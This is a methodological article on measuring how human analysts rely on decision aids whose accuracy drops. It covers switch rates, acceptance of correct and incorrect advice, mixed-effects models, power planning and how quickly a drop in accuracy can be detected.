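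The experimenter can't choose between the last two columns without knowing how well the analyst judges their own answers. A fall in switch rate from 100% to 81% can be ideal for one analyst but slightly wrong for another. Asking for a confidence rating with each first answer provides most of the missing information, but the experimenter should check the ratings against the analyst's actual accuracy. If an analyst is right on only 75% of the answers they call 90% certain, the benchmark should use 75% for those answers.

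### Errors that overlap

In practice, aids and people often fail on the same items. This overlap doesn't change the best switch rate for an analyst who treats all disagreements alike, because the share of items where only the aid is right minus the share where only the analyst is right is always *a* − *h*. It does change how many disagreements there are and how likely the aid is to be right in each. When the errors overlap as far as possible, as in the earlier example, the 90% aid is right in every disagreement and the 60% aid is right in none.

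Overlap between the aid's errors and the analyst's matters more when analysts use their own confidence to decide whether to follow the aid, because it makes the aid least accurate where they most want help. Take an analyst who is right on 85% of the easier images and 55% of the harder ones. If the aid is 60% accurate on both, they should follow it on the harder images. If it is 70% accurate on the easier images and 50% on the harder ones, its overall accuracy is still 60%, but they should never follow it. The schedule in the running example puts the same share of errors in the easier and harder halves, which keeps the benchmark easy to calculate but makes the aid more useful than many real systems of the same accuracy.

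### Costs and base rates

So far every error has counted the same, but suppose that missing a military vehicle is twice as bad as raising a false alarm. The analyst should then answer "military" whenever the probability that the vehicle is military exceeds one third. If they are 70% sure that a vehicle is civilian and an aid that is 60% accurate calls it military, the probability that it is military rises from 30% to 39%, and they should switch. If they are 70% sure that it is military and an aid that is 80% accurate calls it civilian, the probability that it is military is still 37%, and they should keep their answer. Because the analyst should follow the less accurate aid in the first case but not the more accurate one in the second, the experimenter needs separate benchmarks for "military" and "civilian" recommendations.

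Penalties can also depend on whether the analyst followed the aid. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) gave 24 people a 90% accurate aid for deciding whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, and expected them to be about 90% accurate without it. Wrongly accepting the aid's advice lost nine times as many points as wrongly rejecting it. Someone who always followed the aid through a block of 600 decisions would gain 540 points and lose 540. Someone just as accurate who ignored it, and whose errors were unrelated to the aid's, would finish with about 430. The participants knew only that accepting wrong advice carried a substantially larger penalty, so they couldn't have worked out the ideal policy exactly. An experimenter who wants to hold analysts to a benchmark should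 tell them the penalty for each error.

How far reliance should move also depends on the mix of items. When half the vehicles are military and the errors are evenly split, a 90% aid is right 90% of the time whichever answer it gives. If only one vehicle in ten were military, an aid that classified 90% of each type correctly would be right about half the time when it answered "military" and almost 99% of the time when it answered "civilian". People seem to respond to this difference. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that the larger the share of alarms that were correct, the more often people accepted alarms without checking. The same was true of silences.

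### Aids that are nearly always wrong

A two-choice aid is least useful when it is right 50% of the time. An aid that is right 10% of the time is as useful as one that is right 90% of the time if the analyst knows its accuracy, because the analyst can pick the opposite answer. When the 10% aid agrees with an analyst who is 70% accurate, the analyst has only a 21% chance of being right and should change their answer.

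When there are only two options, an analyst can use an aid that is usually wrong by choosing the opposite of its answer. This is a reason to keep the aid's accuracy at 50% or above. Below 50%, lower accuracy makes the aid more informative, so ignoring it, with a switch rate of zero, is no longer the best response. With sixteen options, knowing that the aid is wrong still leaves fifteen possible answers.

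### How people compare with the benchmark

People's performance with an aid seems to come closest to the best achievable when the aid is poor. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, had participants make two-choice judgments alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% accurate. The two better aids improved performance, but the 60% aid did not. Yet participants performed near the best level achievable with the 60% aid, and far below the levels achievable with the better ones.

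Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, attributes this to a general tendency to ignore aids, rather than to wise handling of bad ones. The ideal strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people who ignore aids anyway will look sensible when the aid is poor.

The running example shows how large this effect can be. Signal detection theory treats each image as producing some strength of evidence, which the analyst compares with a cutoff before answering "military". An ideal user lowers the cutoff when the aid says "military" and raises it when the aid says "civilian". The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment on the same question, give the size of the shift as

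ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] / *d*′,

where *d*′ is the distance between the average evidence for military and civilian vehicles, in standard deviations. This version assumes equal costs, equal numbers of each vehicle and an aid that errs equally often on both. An analyst who is 70% accurate has a *d*′ of about 1.05, so the ideal shift is 2.1 standard deviations for a 90% aid and 0.4 for a 60% aid. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of two analysts who pay no attention to how good the aid is.

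| Aid accuracy | Ideal user | Analyst who never switches | Analyst who switches in a random quarter of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.2% | 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 81.7% | 70% | 72.5% |
| 60% | 71.3% | 70% | 67.5% |

The analyst who never switches falls 20 points short of ideal performance with the 90% aid and about one point short with the 60% aid, even though they behave the same way with both. An experimenter who measured only this shortfall might conclude that the analyst had adjusted well to the drop in accuracy.

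People also under-use good aids when they know how good the aid is. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments with 36 to 40 people each, who judged whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange. They told participants the aid was 93% accurate and gave feedback after every item. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by always copying it. By the formula *h* + *s*(*a* − *h*), they performed as if they had switched to the aid's answer in about two thirds of disagreements, although the simplest good policy was to switch every time. A running score in the third experiment, with points for correct answers and penalties for errors, made no obvious difference.

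Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with what seven possible strategies would produce. Participants' overall performance was closest to that expected from probability matching, in which a person defers to the aid as often as the aid is right. The analyst at the start of this section used this strategy. But participants' tendency to answer "orange" or "blue" after each recommendation shifted much less than probability matching predicts, so they may have been using a different strategy that worked about as well.

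*Leaving money on the table* (2026), a larger experiment with 127 people, varied both the aid's accuracy and the difficulty of the task. Performance fell furthest below the ideal with the most accurate aid and on the hardest task, the two situations in which people had the most to gain. The paper concludes that people do not increase their reliance enough when the aid gets better or the task gets harder.

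Other research reports over-reliance on poor aids. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that people rely less on an aid as it gets worse, but below about 75% accuracy they may keep relying on it when they would do better to ignore it. The two findings could both hold if people adjust their reliance in the right direction but not far enough, leaving it too low with a good aid and too high with a poor one. In the running example, an analyst who adjusts too little might lower their switch rate from 65% to 45% when the benchmark falls from 100% to 27%.

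One experiment seems to contradict this. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had 132 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from an image classifier that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Participants saw the classifier's confidence as well as its answer, and received feedback. Their performance improved with all three classifiers, including the least accurate, and the researchers call the participants' reliance close to optimal.

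People benefited from an aid less accurate than themselves, which they could not have done by always following it or always ignoring it. This is good evidence that they used item-by-item confidence. The claim that they used the aid optimally is weaker, because the researchers' upper bound counts an item as correct whenever either the person or the classifier is right, which no real user could achieve without knowing the answers. In the running example, with independent errors, this bound would be 88% for the 60% aid, although an ideal user could reach only 71%. People probably came close to the bound in the photograph task because the classifier also did badly on the images they were unsure about, and overlapping errors lower the bound. The task was also unusually favourable, since people are experts at recognising cats and chairs and have a good idea of when they are guessing.

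*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* uses "efficiency" in yet another sense. It compares the distribution of response times with and without an aid, which measures how quickly people process an item rather than how close they come to the most correct answers. In its first experiment, each participant had an 82% accurate aid, a 50% accurate aid and no aid in separate sessions of 400 items. By this measure, correct recommendations neither sped up nor slowed processing overall.

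The experimenters excluded four of the 36 participants because they were right less than half the time on difficult items when the 82% aid was wrong. They took this as a sign that these participants weren't engaging with the task. But if those participants were less than 82% accurate on difficult items alone, following the aid was reasonable and would produce the same low scores. Excluding the people who relied most on the aid also makes the remaining sample look more independent than the full group was. Experimenters studying reliance should exclude people for failing unaided items, never for agreeing with the aid when it is wrong.

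### Advice and triggers

The way people use an aid may also change with its accuracy. In the model that Strickland and colleagues fitted to their air traffic data, evidence for "conflict" and "no conflict" builds up separately, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. A recommendation can add to the evidence for the answer it supports, or hold back the evidence for the other answer. Only the first effect can trigger a response before the person has properly looked at the aircraft, because holding back one answer doesn't produce the other.

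With the 90% aid, participants mainly held back the answer it didn't recommend. They were right 94% of the time when the aid was right and 73% when it was wrong, or about 92% overall. On items matched to those the aid got right, they were right 89% of the time without it. Loft and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, then compared 75% and 95% accurate aids in a similar task. Participants treated the 75% aid mostly as an adviser, while the 95% aid's recommendations directly influenced their answers. Those who showed more of this direct influence also reported more trust in the aid.

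The heavy penalty for accepting wrong advice may explain the caution with the 90% aid, so these studies don't establish an accuracy at which an adviser becomes a trigger. They do suggest that a drop from 90% to 60% could change whether analysts form their own view of an item, as well as how often they switch. An analyst who uses the aid as a trigger never forms a view, and so can't compare the aid's accuracy with their own confidence. Requiring a first answer before the recommendation, as in the running example, makes analysts form one, so results from this design may understate how readily the same analysts would accept recommendations that appear alongside the image.

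### The 70% threshold

People who build or buy decision aids often quote a rule that an aid less than about 70% accurate is worse than no aid. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who compared performance with imperfect aids and with no aid across published experiments. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* repeats it as a critical threshold of 70–75%.

The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to give to more controllers. For the agency, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) examined the 2007 review's threshold in *Separation Management*. They describe that review as informal. It covered experiments in which people could see the raw information, worked both with and without an imperfect aid, and knew or had learned that the aid made mistakes. Rein and colleagues repeated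 the analysis more rigorously with 12 studies. They found that aids helped more as their accuracy rose and began to help at 65% accuracy, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the threshold is very uncertain.

A more precise estimate wouldn't give a universal threshold. For people who always follow the aid, the break-even point is their own accuracy, which varies. An ideal user has no break-even point, because they can ignore a useless aid without losing anything. A threshold of 70% must therefore depend partly on how accurate the participants in those experiments were, how much they over-relied on poor aids, and how much time and attention the aids took up. The analyst in the running example is also 70% accurate, but that is a coincidence and doesn't support the rule.

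The aid's accuracy depends on what the evaluator counts. The aviation software exceeded the 65% threshold when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly left alone, and fell below even 39% when they did not. Intelligence warning has the same problem. Software that reports every day that no coup is under way will be right nearly every day and may still be worthless.

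### Choosing the accuracy levels

The two accuracy levels should lie on either side of the analysts' own accuracy. If analysts are right 70% of the time and the aid drops from 95% to 85%, the benchmark for reliance hardly changes, so an unchanged switch rate could reflect either good judgment or inattention. The levels should also not be too close to the analysts' accuracy. Analysts who always followed a 65% aid would get only two more answers wrong in 40 than they would on their own, which gives them little reason to change. Levels of 90% and 60% are far enough from 70% to matter.

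They may still be wrong for some individuals. If analysts' own accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, about one in ten will be less than 60% accurate, and for them the aid is worth following even after the drop. Averaging them with the others would make the group look less responsive than it should be.

The experimenter therefore has to measure analysts' own accuracy before setting the aid's accuracy levels, and again for each person in the experiment. The 20 practice images in the running example are too few for this, since they leave a standard error of about 10 points for a single analyst. Sixty images would reduce it to about 6 points. The 80 first answers in the main experiment provide more evidence without adding trials, but analysts might try less hard when they know a recommendation is coming. Comparing accuracy on those answers with accuracy in a longer practice block would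 show whether they do.

The experimenter could add another group of 20 analysts whose aid falls only from 90% to 80%. The benchmark for that group falls slightly or not at all. If its switch rate falls as much as in the group whose aid drops to 60%, the analysts are reacting to the drop in accuracy and ignoring whether the aid is still more accurate than they are.

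## Measuring reliance and detecting a shift in it

For every item in the running example, the experimenter records the analyst's first answer, the aid's recommendation and the analyst's final answer. Researchers calculate reliance scores from such records in many ways, and several of these scores change with the aid's accuracy even if the analyst treats the aid the same way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found no agreed set of measures. They also found that few researchers follow reliance over time, which may be why the effect of accuracy on these scores gets so little attention.

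### Agreement and switching

The simplest score is raw agreement:

raw agreement = final answers that match the recommendation / all items.

Agreement can be measured without a first answer or an answer key. But an analyst who never saw the aid's answers would still often agree with them, because both are often right. If their errors are independent, they agree on a share *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) of items, where *a* is the aid's accuracy and *h* is the analyst's own. An analyst who is right 70% of the time would agree with the 90% aid on 66% of items and with the 60% aid on 54%. Agreement therefore falls by 12 points even if the analyst ignores the aid. With the fully overlapping errors described earlier, it would instead rise from 80% to 90%.

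High agreement can also hide how rarely people change their minds. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants answered questions with advice from several AIs. When the AIs were divided, participants' agreement averaged 67% to 73% in the three tasks, but they switched answers in only 28% to 44% of disagreements.

The switch rate leaves out the items on which the analyst and the aid agreed from the start:

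switch rate = changes to the aid's answer / items where the first answer differs from the aid's.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance the same way in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and point out that it has no meaning on an item where the person and the AI agree.

Even the switch rate can fall when the analyst has not changed. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from fields such as skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, so they evidently have some sense of when they are mistaken. In the running example, the aid is right in 79% of disagreements in the first phase and 39% in the second. An analyst who adopted right and wrong answers at those same two rates in both phases would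 switch in 31% of disagreements before the drop and 25% after it.

This artefact equals the gap between the two acceptance rates multiplied by the change in how often the aid is right when it disagrees with the analyst. Here that is 14 points × 0.40, or about 6 points. The artefact would be larger for an analyst who was better at telling good advice from bad.

### Correct and incorrect advice

The experimenter can avoid this artefact by calculating separate rates for disagreements in which the aid is right and for those in which it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis list these rates as "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". The table shows both for the analyst just described, who responds to the aid in the same way throughout.

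| Measure | Formula | 90% aid | 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | final answers matching the aid / all items | 77% | 66% |
| Switch rate | switches to the aid / all disagreements | 31% | 25% |
| Switches to wrong advice | switches to wrong advice / all disagreements | 4% | 12% |
| Acceptance of correct advice | switches to correct advice / disagreements where the aid is right | 34% | 34% |
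| Rejection of incorrect advice | first answers kept / disagreements where the aid is wrong | 80% | 80% |

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the quantity in the third row, which triples here because the aid gives more bad advice for the analyst to accept. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the term for the share of *wrong* recommendations that people switch to, which would stay at 20%. Neither definition compares the analyst's reliance with the benchmark, so an experimenter who reports "over-reliance" has to give the formula.

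Estimating the separate rates requires an answer key and a lot of data. In a 40-item phase with an aid that is 90% accurate, each analyst has only about three disagreements in which the aid is wrong. A group of 20 analysts has about 56 such disagreements, which is enough for a group estimate.

Berger and colleagues also convert the two acceptance rates into the measures of signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of correct advice a person accepts and *F* the share of incorrect advice, then

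*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Here *d*′ measures how well the person tells correct advice from incorrect, and *c* measures their general reluctance to accept it. Rates of 34% and 20% give a *d*′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6. An analyst who simply grows warier after a drop should show a higher *c* and much the same *d*′.

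The distinction matters because people can score better without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people accepted correct advice or overrode incorrect advice on 61.8% of trials, and on 66.9% when the AI's advice included more detail and explanations. The score rose because people accepted more advice, which was usually right, but they were no better at telling when it was wrong. Accepting more advice would help much less if the aid were right only 60% of the time.

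Guo and colleagues measure the same distinction in lost performance. Their reliance loss is what a perfectly discerning person would lose by switching as often as the analyst does. Their discrimination loss is the additional loss from switching on the wrong items. If the analyst switches in a random half of disagreements with the 60% aid on the 40 images where their own chance of being right is 55%, 65%, 75% or 85%, they can expect 26 correct answers. The best possible expected score is 28.5, or 28 at that switch rate. The reliance loss is therefore half an answer, and the discrimination loss is two answers.

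If the same analyst switches in a random 70% of disagreements with the 90% aid, the reliance loss is 1.4 answers and the discrimination loss is 1.0. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest gain that combining the person and the AI could give over the better of the two alone. That gain is zero with the 90% aid and these images, so the experimenter should report the losses as numbers of answers.

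### Numerical estimates

Analysts also estimate quantities, such as the number of vehicles at a base, and rarely adopt another figure exactly. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

If the analyst first estimates 200, the aid's estimate is 300 and the analyst settles on 240, the weight is 40/100, or 0.4. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review has this fraction upside down, and its formula for relative self-reliance always equals 1, so neither formula is usable as printed.

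The absolute values remove the direction of the change, so an analyst who moved from 200 to 160 would also score 0.4. Without them, that analyst would score −0.4. The fraction is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, a tiny revision can produce a very large score.

The average weight analysts give to advice can also mislead. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) proposes that people first decide whether to use the advice and then how far to move towards it. An average weight of 0.4 could mean everyone moved 40% of the way, or 40% of analysts adopted the advice completely and the rest ignored it. Reporting both the share of analysts who moved and the average weight among them distinguishes these cases.

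### Measuring reliance without an answer key

Suppose nobody knows whether the vehicle in a photograph is military. The experimenter can still tell a random half of the analysts that the aid says "military" and the other half that it says "civilian". Apart from chance, the two halves would have answered alike without advice, so any further difference is due to the recommendation:

reliance = share answering "military" when the aid says "military" − share answering "military" when it says "civilian".

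If eight of ten analysts answer "military" after that recommendation and five of ten do so after the opposite one, the difference is 30 percentage points.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) provides a theory for interpreting this difference. It describes each decision by what the person would do under each possible recommendation. A person who would give the same answer either way ignores the aid, one who would follow either recommendation complies, and one who would do the opposite defies it. The difference equals the share of decisions on which people comply minus the share on which they defy. If nobody defies the aid, a difference of 30 points means that the recommendation determined 30% of the answers. It is reasonable to assume nobody does when the aid is usually right, but that could change if analysts came to think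 it was usually wrong.

This measure also avoids the artefact in the switch rate. It estimates how often analysts would switch if the aid disagreed with every first answer, so it doesn't depend on which disagreements the aid produces. For the analyst in the table, it is 24% in both phases.

On each of these items, the aid is wrong for half the analysts, whichever answer is correct, so the experimenter can use only a few of them. In a 40-item phase, eight such items give each analyst four correct recommendations on average. If the aid is right on all 32 other items, its expected accuracy is 90%. If it is right on 20 of them, its expected accuracy is 60%. With ten analysts on each side, the estimate from a single item has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and averaging over eight items reduces this to about 7.

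An experimenter with no answer key can make the same comparison by reversing a real aid's recommendations at random, as long as different analysts see different items reversed and both phases contain some reversals. Reversing 10% in the first phase and 40% in the second would lower the expected accuracy of a 90% accurate aid to 82% and then 58%. With 20 analysts, the first phase would contain about 80 reversed recommendations and 720 unaltered ones. The standard error for reliance would be about 6 points in the first phase, 4 in the second, and 7 for the change between them.

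*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a related design that randomises whether a recommendation appears, instead of its direction. The paper measures how AI advice affects people's errors, but its design can also make raw agreement usable as a measure of reliance. Suppose answers match the recommendation 66% of the time when analysts don't see it and 80% of the time when they do. The recommendation has then changed 14% of answers. Dividing by the 34% that didn't already match gives a switch rate of 41%, without collecting analysts' answers before they see the recommendation.

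### Whether to ask for a first answer

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave an answer before seeing the advice. This makes the switch rate easy to calculate, but it may also change how much people rely on the advice. Analysts have to form a view they might otherwise have skipped, and one who has just committed to "civilian" may defend that answer.

There is little evidence that giving a first answer changes behaviour. In the blue-and-orange experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, participants gave only one answer per image, and trust fell in both groups. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the design with a first answer added, and trust stayed flat. They suggest that answering first may have changed how participants saw the advice in relation to their own performance.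 But the two experiments had different participants, so comparing them can't show that the first answer made the difference, and the comparison concerns trust, not acceptance.

A direct test is simple to run. The experimenter shows a random half of the analysts the recommendation together with the image, asks the other half for a first answer, and compares them on a measure that works for both. The opposite-recommendation difference is one. With an answer key, acceptance rates are another, because Berger and colleagues' formula for accuracy with advice can be rearranged to give

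acceptance of correct advice = (accuracy when the aid is right − *h*) / (1 − *h*),

acceptance of incorrect advice = 1 − (accuracy when the aid is wrong / *h*).

Suppose analysts are right on 70% of items when they work alone, 85% when the aid is right and 56% when it is wrong. They then accept advice that contradicts their own answer half the time when it is correct and a fifth of the time when it is incorrect.

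Researchers can also collect first answers in an earlier session, so that nobody has to contradict an answer they gave seconds ago. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judge all 20 cases alone before seeing any recommendations. However, people don't always answer a blurred image the same way twice, and some of those changes will look like switches to the aid's recommendation. Repeating a few images without advice shows how often people change their answers anyway.

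In a first experiment, it is still better to ask analysts for their own answer before they see the aid's, because this gives the most information per analyst. If the agency's aid will draft an assessment before the analyst has formed a view, the experimenter should also run a version in which analysts give no first answer.

### What one analyst's data can show

Forty items with the 90% aid produce about 14 disagreements, and 40 with the 60% aid produce about 18. Only these count towards the switch rate. If the analyst's underlying rate falls from 70% to 50%, the standard error of the observed fall is

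√(0.7 × 0.3 / 13.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 18.4) = 0.17,

or 17 points. A 95% confidence interval around an observed fall of 20 points runs from a rise of 13 to a fall of 53.

An experimenter who classified analysts by their observed change in reliance would often be wrong. About one in eight analysts whose reliance really fell by 20 points would show no fall, and about one in eight whose reliance stayed at 60% would appear to fall by 20 points or more. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point fall in one analyst, the experimenter would need about 230 items in each phase. At half a minute per item, the two phases would take nearly four hours.

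The group's average is much more precise. If all 20 analysts in the drop group lowered their rates by 20 points, the average fall would have a standard error of about 4 points.

The spread of the individual changes can also help show whether analysts adjusted by similar amounts. If every analyst adjusted by 20 points, chance alone would give the observed changes a standard deviation of about 17 points. If half adjusted by 40 points and half not at all, the standard deviation would be about 26 points. Twenty analysts would probably be enough to detect that difference, but not to identify with confidence which of them had adjusted.

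### A model for the group

A mixed-effects logistic model analyses all the disagreements together while allowing for the fact that many of them come from the same person. Each row of data is one disagreement, and the outcome is whether the analyst switched. With *p* as the probability of switching, the model is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁·phase + β₂·group + β₃·(phase × group) + *u* + *v*·phase + *w*.

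Phase is 0 for the first 40 items and 1 for the rest. Group is 0 for analysts whose aid stays 90% accurate and 1 for those whose aid becomes less accurate. The left-hand side is the log odds of switching, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

The coefficient β₁ is the change over time in the constant group, and β₂ is any difference between the groups before the drop. The phase-by-group interaction, β₃, is the extra change in the drop group, which the experiment is designed to measure. Suppose the switching rate goes from 70% to 65% in the constant group and from 70% to 50% in the drop group. In log odds, these are changes of −0.23 and −0.85, so β₃ is −0.62. This means the drop roughly halved the odds of switching, beyond the effect of time. The experimenter should also report the predicted percentages, because the same change in log odds corresponds to different changes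 in percentage points depending on the starting rate.

The last three terms describe variation among analysts and photographs. Each analyst has a general readiness to switch, *u*, and an individual slope, *v*, which is the difference between their change across phases and their group's. Each photograph has its own tendency to make people switch, *w*. Leaving out the individual slopes would mean assuming that every analyst in a group changes by the same amount, and would usually make the estimate of the interaction look more precise than it is.

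The constant group doesn't remove the artefact in the switch rate, because the share of disagreements in which the aid is right changes only in the drop group. If an answer key exists, the experimenter should add a term for whether the aid was right on each item, so that the interaction compares disagreements of the same kind.

Fitting individual slopes doesn't make it possible to classify individual analysts. The model pulls each analyst's estimate towards the group average, especially when that analyst's data are noisy. Suppose the true falls in reliance average 20 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points between analysts. An analyst with an observed fall of 40 points would get an estimate of about 29, and one with no observed fall would get about 11. Either estimate could be wrong by 22 points in each direction, so the second analyst may have adjusted as much as the first.

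### Planning the number of analysts

Standard formulas for sample size don't handle the varying number of disagreements well. Simulation does, and it takes four steps.

1. Choose plausible values for the switch rates in each group and phase, and for how much analysts, their changes and the photographs vary.
2. Generate an artificial experiment from those values, including first answers, recommendations and switches.
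3. Fit the planned model and note whether the interaction is statistically significant.
4. Repeat this a thousand times. The share of significant results is the power, the chance of detecting an effect of the size assumed.

*More Isn't Always Better* provides a starting estimate of how much people differ. In the tasks described above, switch rates had standard deviations of 24 to 34 points. Each person's rate is based on a limited number of disagreements, so some of that spread is chance and the true spread is smaller. How much people's *changes* vary is a more important input, but there is little evidence to base it on, so the experimenter should try several values.

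A rough calculation on percentages assumes that true changes have a standard deviation of 15 points in both groups and that the constant group's average doesn't change. With 20 analysts per group, the power to detect a 20-point fall is about 79%. The power to detect a 10-point fall is only 28%, and raising it to 80% would take about 80 analysts per group. If the standard deviation is 25 points instead, the power to detect a 20-point fall with 20 analysts per group drops to about 55%.

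The power to detect the 20-point fall would rise from 79% to about 90% with twice as many items, and to about 97% with twice as many analysts. Adding items helps less because it reduces only the noise within each analyst. If analysts are scarce, longer sessions are the next best option, though fatigue limits their length.

### Reliance and trust in the same experiment

Holland and colleagues measured both switching and trust while the aid's accuracy changed. They recruited 139 people online and closely followed the task and schedule of Rittenberg and colleagues. Participants saw six blocks of 50 blue-and-orange images, and the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The images were hard, with a true split of 51 to 49, and participants first practised on 25 of them without the aid. In each later trial they answered, saw the recommendation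 and answered again, with no feedback. Every ten trials, they rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves.

The researchers excluded 59 of the 139 participants because less than 56.7% of their first answers, given without the aid, were correct. That left 80 people, 40 in each group. Judging engagement by unaided answers is sound, but this rule removed a large share of the sample, including the people an aid could help most.

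Neither trust nor self-confidence differed between the groups or changed detectably over the blocks. The switch rate changed differently in the two groups (interaction *p* < .001), rising by about 2 points per block in the improving group (*p* = .15) and falling by about 3 in the worsening group (*p* = .05). Neither slope was significant on its own, so the results are evidence of a difference between the groups but do not establish that either group's reliance clearly shifted. The experiment also had no group whose aid had constant accuracy, so the change due to time alone is uncertain.

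The effect was small. Estimated as half the difference between the slopes, it was about 2.5 points of switching for each ten-point change in the aid's accuracy, or 12 to 13 points over the whole range.

Some of that effect may not be adjustment, because Holland and colleagues pooled switches from right and wrong first answers. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone would find the aid right in every disagreement when it is 100% accurate, but in only 30% of disagreements when it is 50% accurate. If participants accepted correct and incorrect advice at the rates Berger and colleagues reported, whatever the aid's accuracy, their switch rate would still differ by about 10 points between those two accuracy levels, which is most of the observed effect. Separate rates for correct and incorrect advice would show whether participants became more willing to accept advice as the aid improved or just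 received correct advice more often.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran a follow-up with 80 people who learned the correct answer after every trial. They expected trust to follow the aid's accuracy now that participants could see its errors, but it still didn't. People who began with the accurate aid reported higher trust throughout, even when their aid had become less accurate than the other group's. This difference is probably less certain than reported, because the degrees of freedom (452 for 80 people) suggest the analysis treated repeated blocks from the same person as independent.

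Holland and Neyedli did not report switching in the follow-up. Performance rose and fell with the aid's accuracy, more steeply in the group whose aid got worse, and they interpret this as over-reliance by people who had started with a good aid. The steeper relationship suggests that this group followed the aid more. But it can't show whether reliance changed, because anyone who accepts a fixed share of recommendations will do better with a better aid.

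Trust can also fall further than reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that lower trust ratings do not consistently bring a matching fall in reliance. The evidence is limited because only one of the six, an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Reliance declined less than trust in that experiment.

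A trust rating is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of reliance, even when both come from the same session. In the running example, the experimenter should make switching the main outcome and ask about trust only at the end. Asking every ten items, as Holland and colleagues did, could prompt analysts to reassess an aid they would otherwise have kept using without question.

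## How soon a drop in accuracy can be noticed

An analyst has no reason to rely on the aid less until something shows that it has got worse. In the running example, where the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% after item 40, how quickly evidence of the drop builds up depends mostly on whether the analyst learns the correct answers. No one could notice the drop sooner than an ideal observer who remembers every item and weighs it correctly, and real analysts will usually be slower. If a phase is too short for the ideal observer to notice the drop, the experimenter can't expect analysts to respond to it within that phase.

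### With feedback

Suppose the observer knows that the aid used to be right 90% of the time and wants to know whether its accuracy has dropped to 60%. After each item, feedback shows whether the recommendation was correct. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of that result from a 60% aid divided by its probability from a 90% aid. A wrong recommendation has a ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4, which is strong evidence of a drop. A correct one has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, which is weak evidence against a drop.

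If the results are independent, the observer multiplies the ratios. Ten items with four errors give 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or about 22 to 1 in favour of a drop. Adding the logarithms of the ratios is equivalent, and it makes averages easier to calculate. When the aid really is 60% accurate, the expected log-likelihood ratio per item is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.2433 + 0.5545 = 0.3112.

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or 3.00. The average evidence reaches that level after 3.00/0.3112 items, which is about 10.

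Individual runs vary a lot around this average. In 38% of ten-item runs, a 60% aid makes three errors or fewer, and the evidence for a drop is then less than 4 to 1. In 17% of runs it makes two or fewer, and the evidence slightly favours no drop. The observer's confidence should also depend on how likely a drop seemed beforehand. If a drop seemed 5% likely, evidence of 20 to 1 raises its probability to about 50%.

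### Without feedback

An analyst who never learns the correct answers can still see whether the aid agrees with them. If their errors are independent, an aid with accuracy *a* agrees with an analyst of accuracy *h* on a share *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) of items. In the running example, that share falls from 66% to 54% at the drop. The expected log-likelihood ratio per item is now

0.54 × ln(0.54/0.66) + 0.46 × ln(0.46/0.34) = −0.1084 + 0.1390 = 0.0307,

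about a tenth of what feedback provides. Evidence of 20 to 1 therefore takes 3.00/0.0307 items on average, or about 98.

The second phase of the running example has only 40 items. By the end of it, the evidence from agreement favors a drop in accuracy by about 3.4 to 1 on average. The analyst will have disagreed with the aid about 18 times, compared with about 14 in the first phase, and chance alone makes such a count vary by about three.

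The time needed depends heavily on how good the analyst is.

| Analyst's own accuracy | Agreement with the 90% aid | Agreement with the 60% aid | Items for evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | never |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 410 |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 98 |
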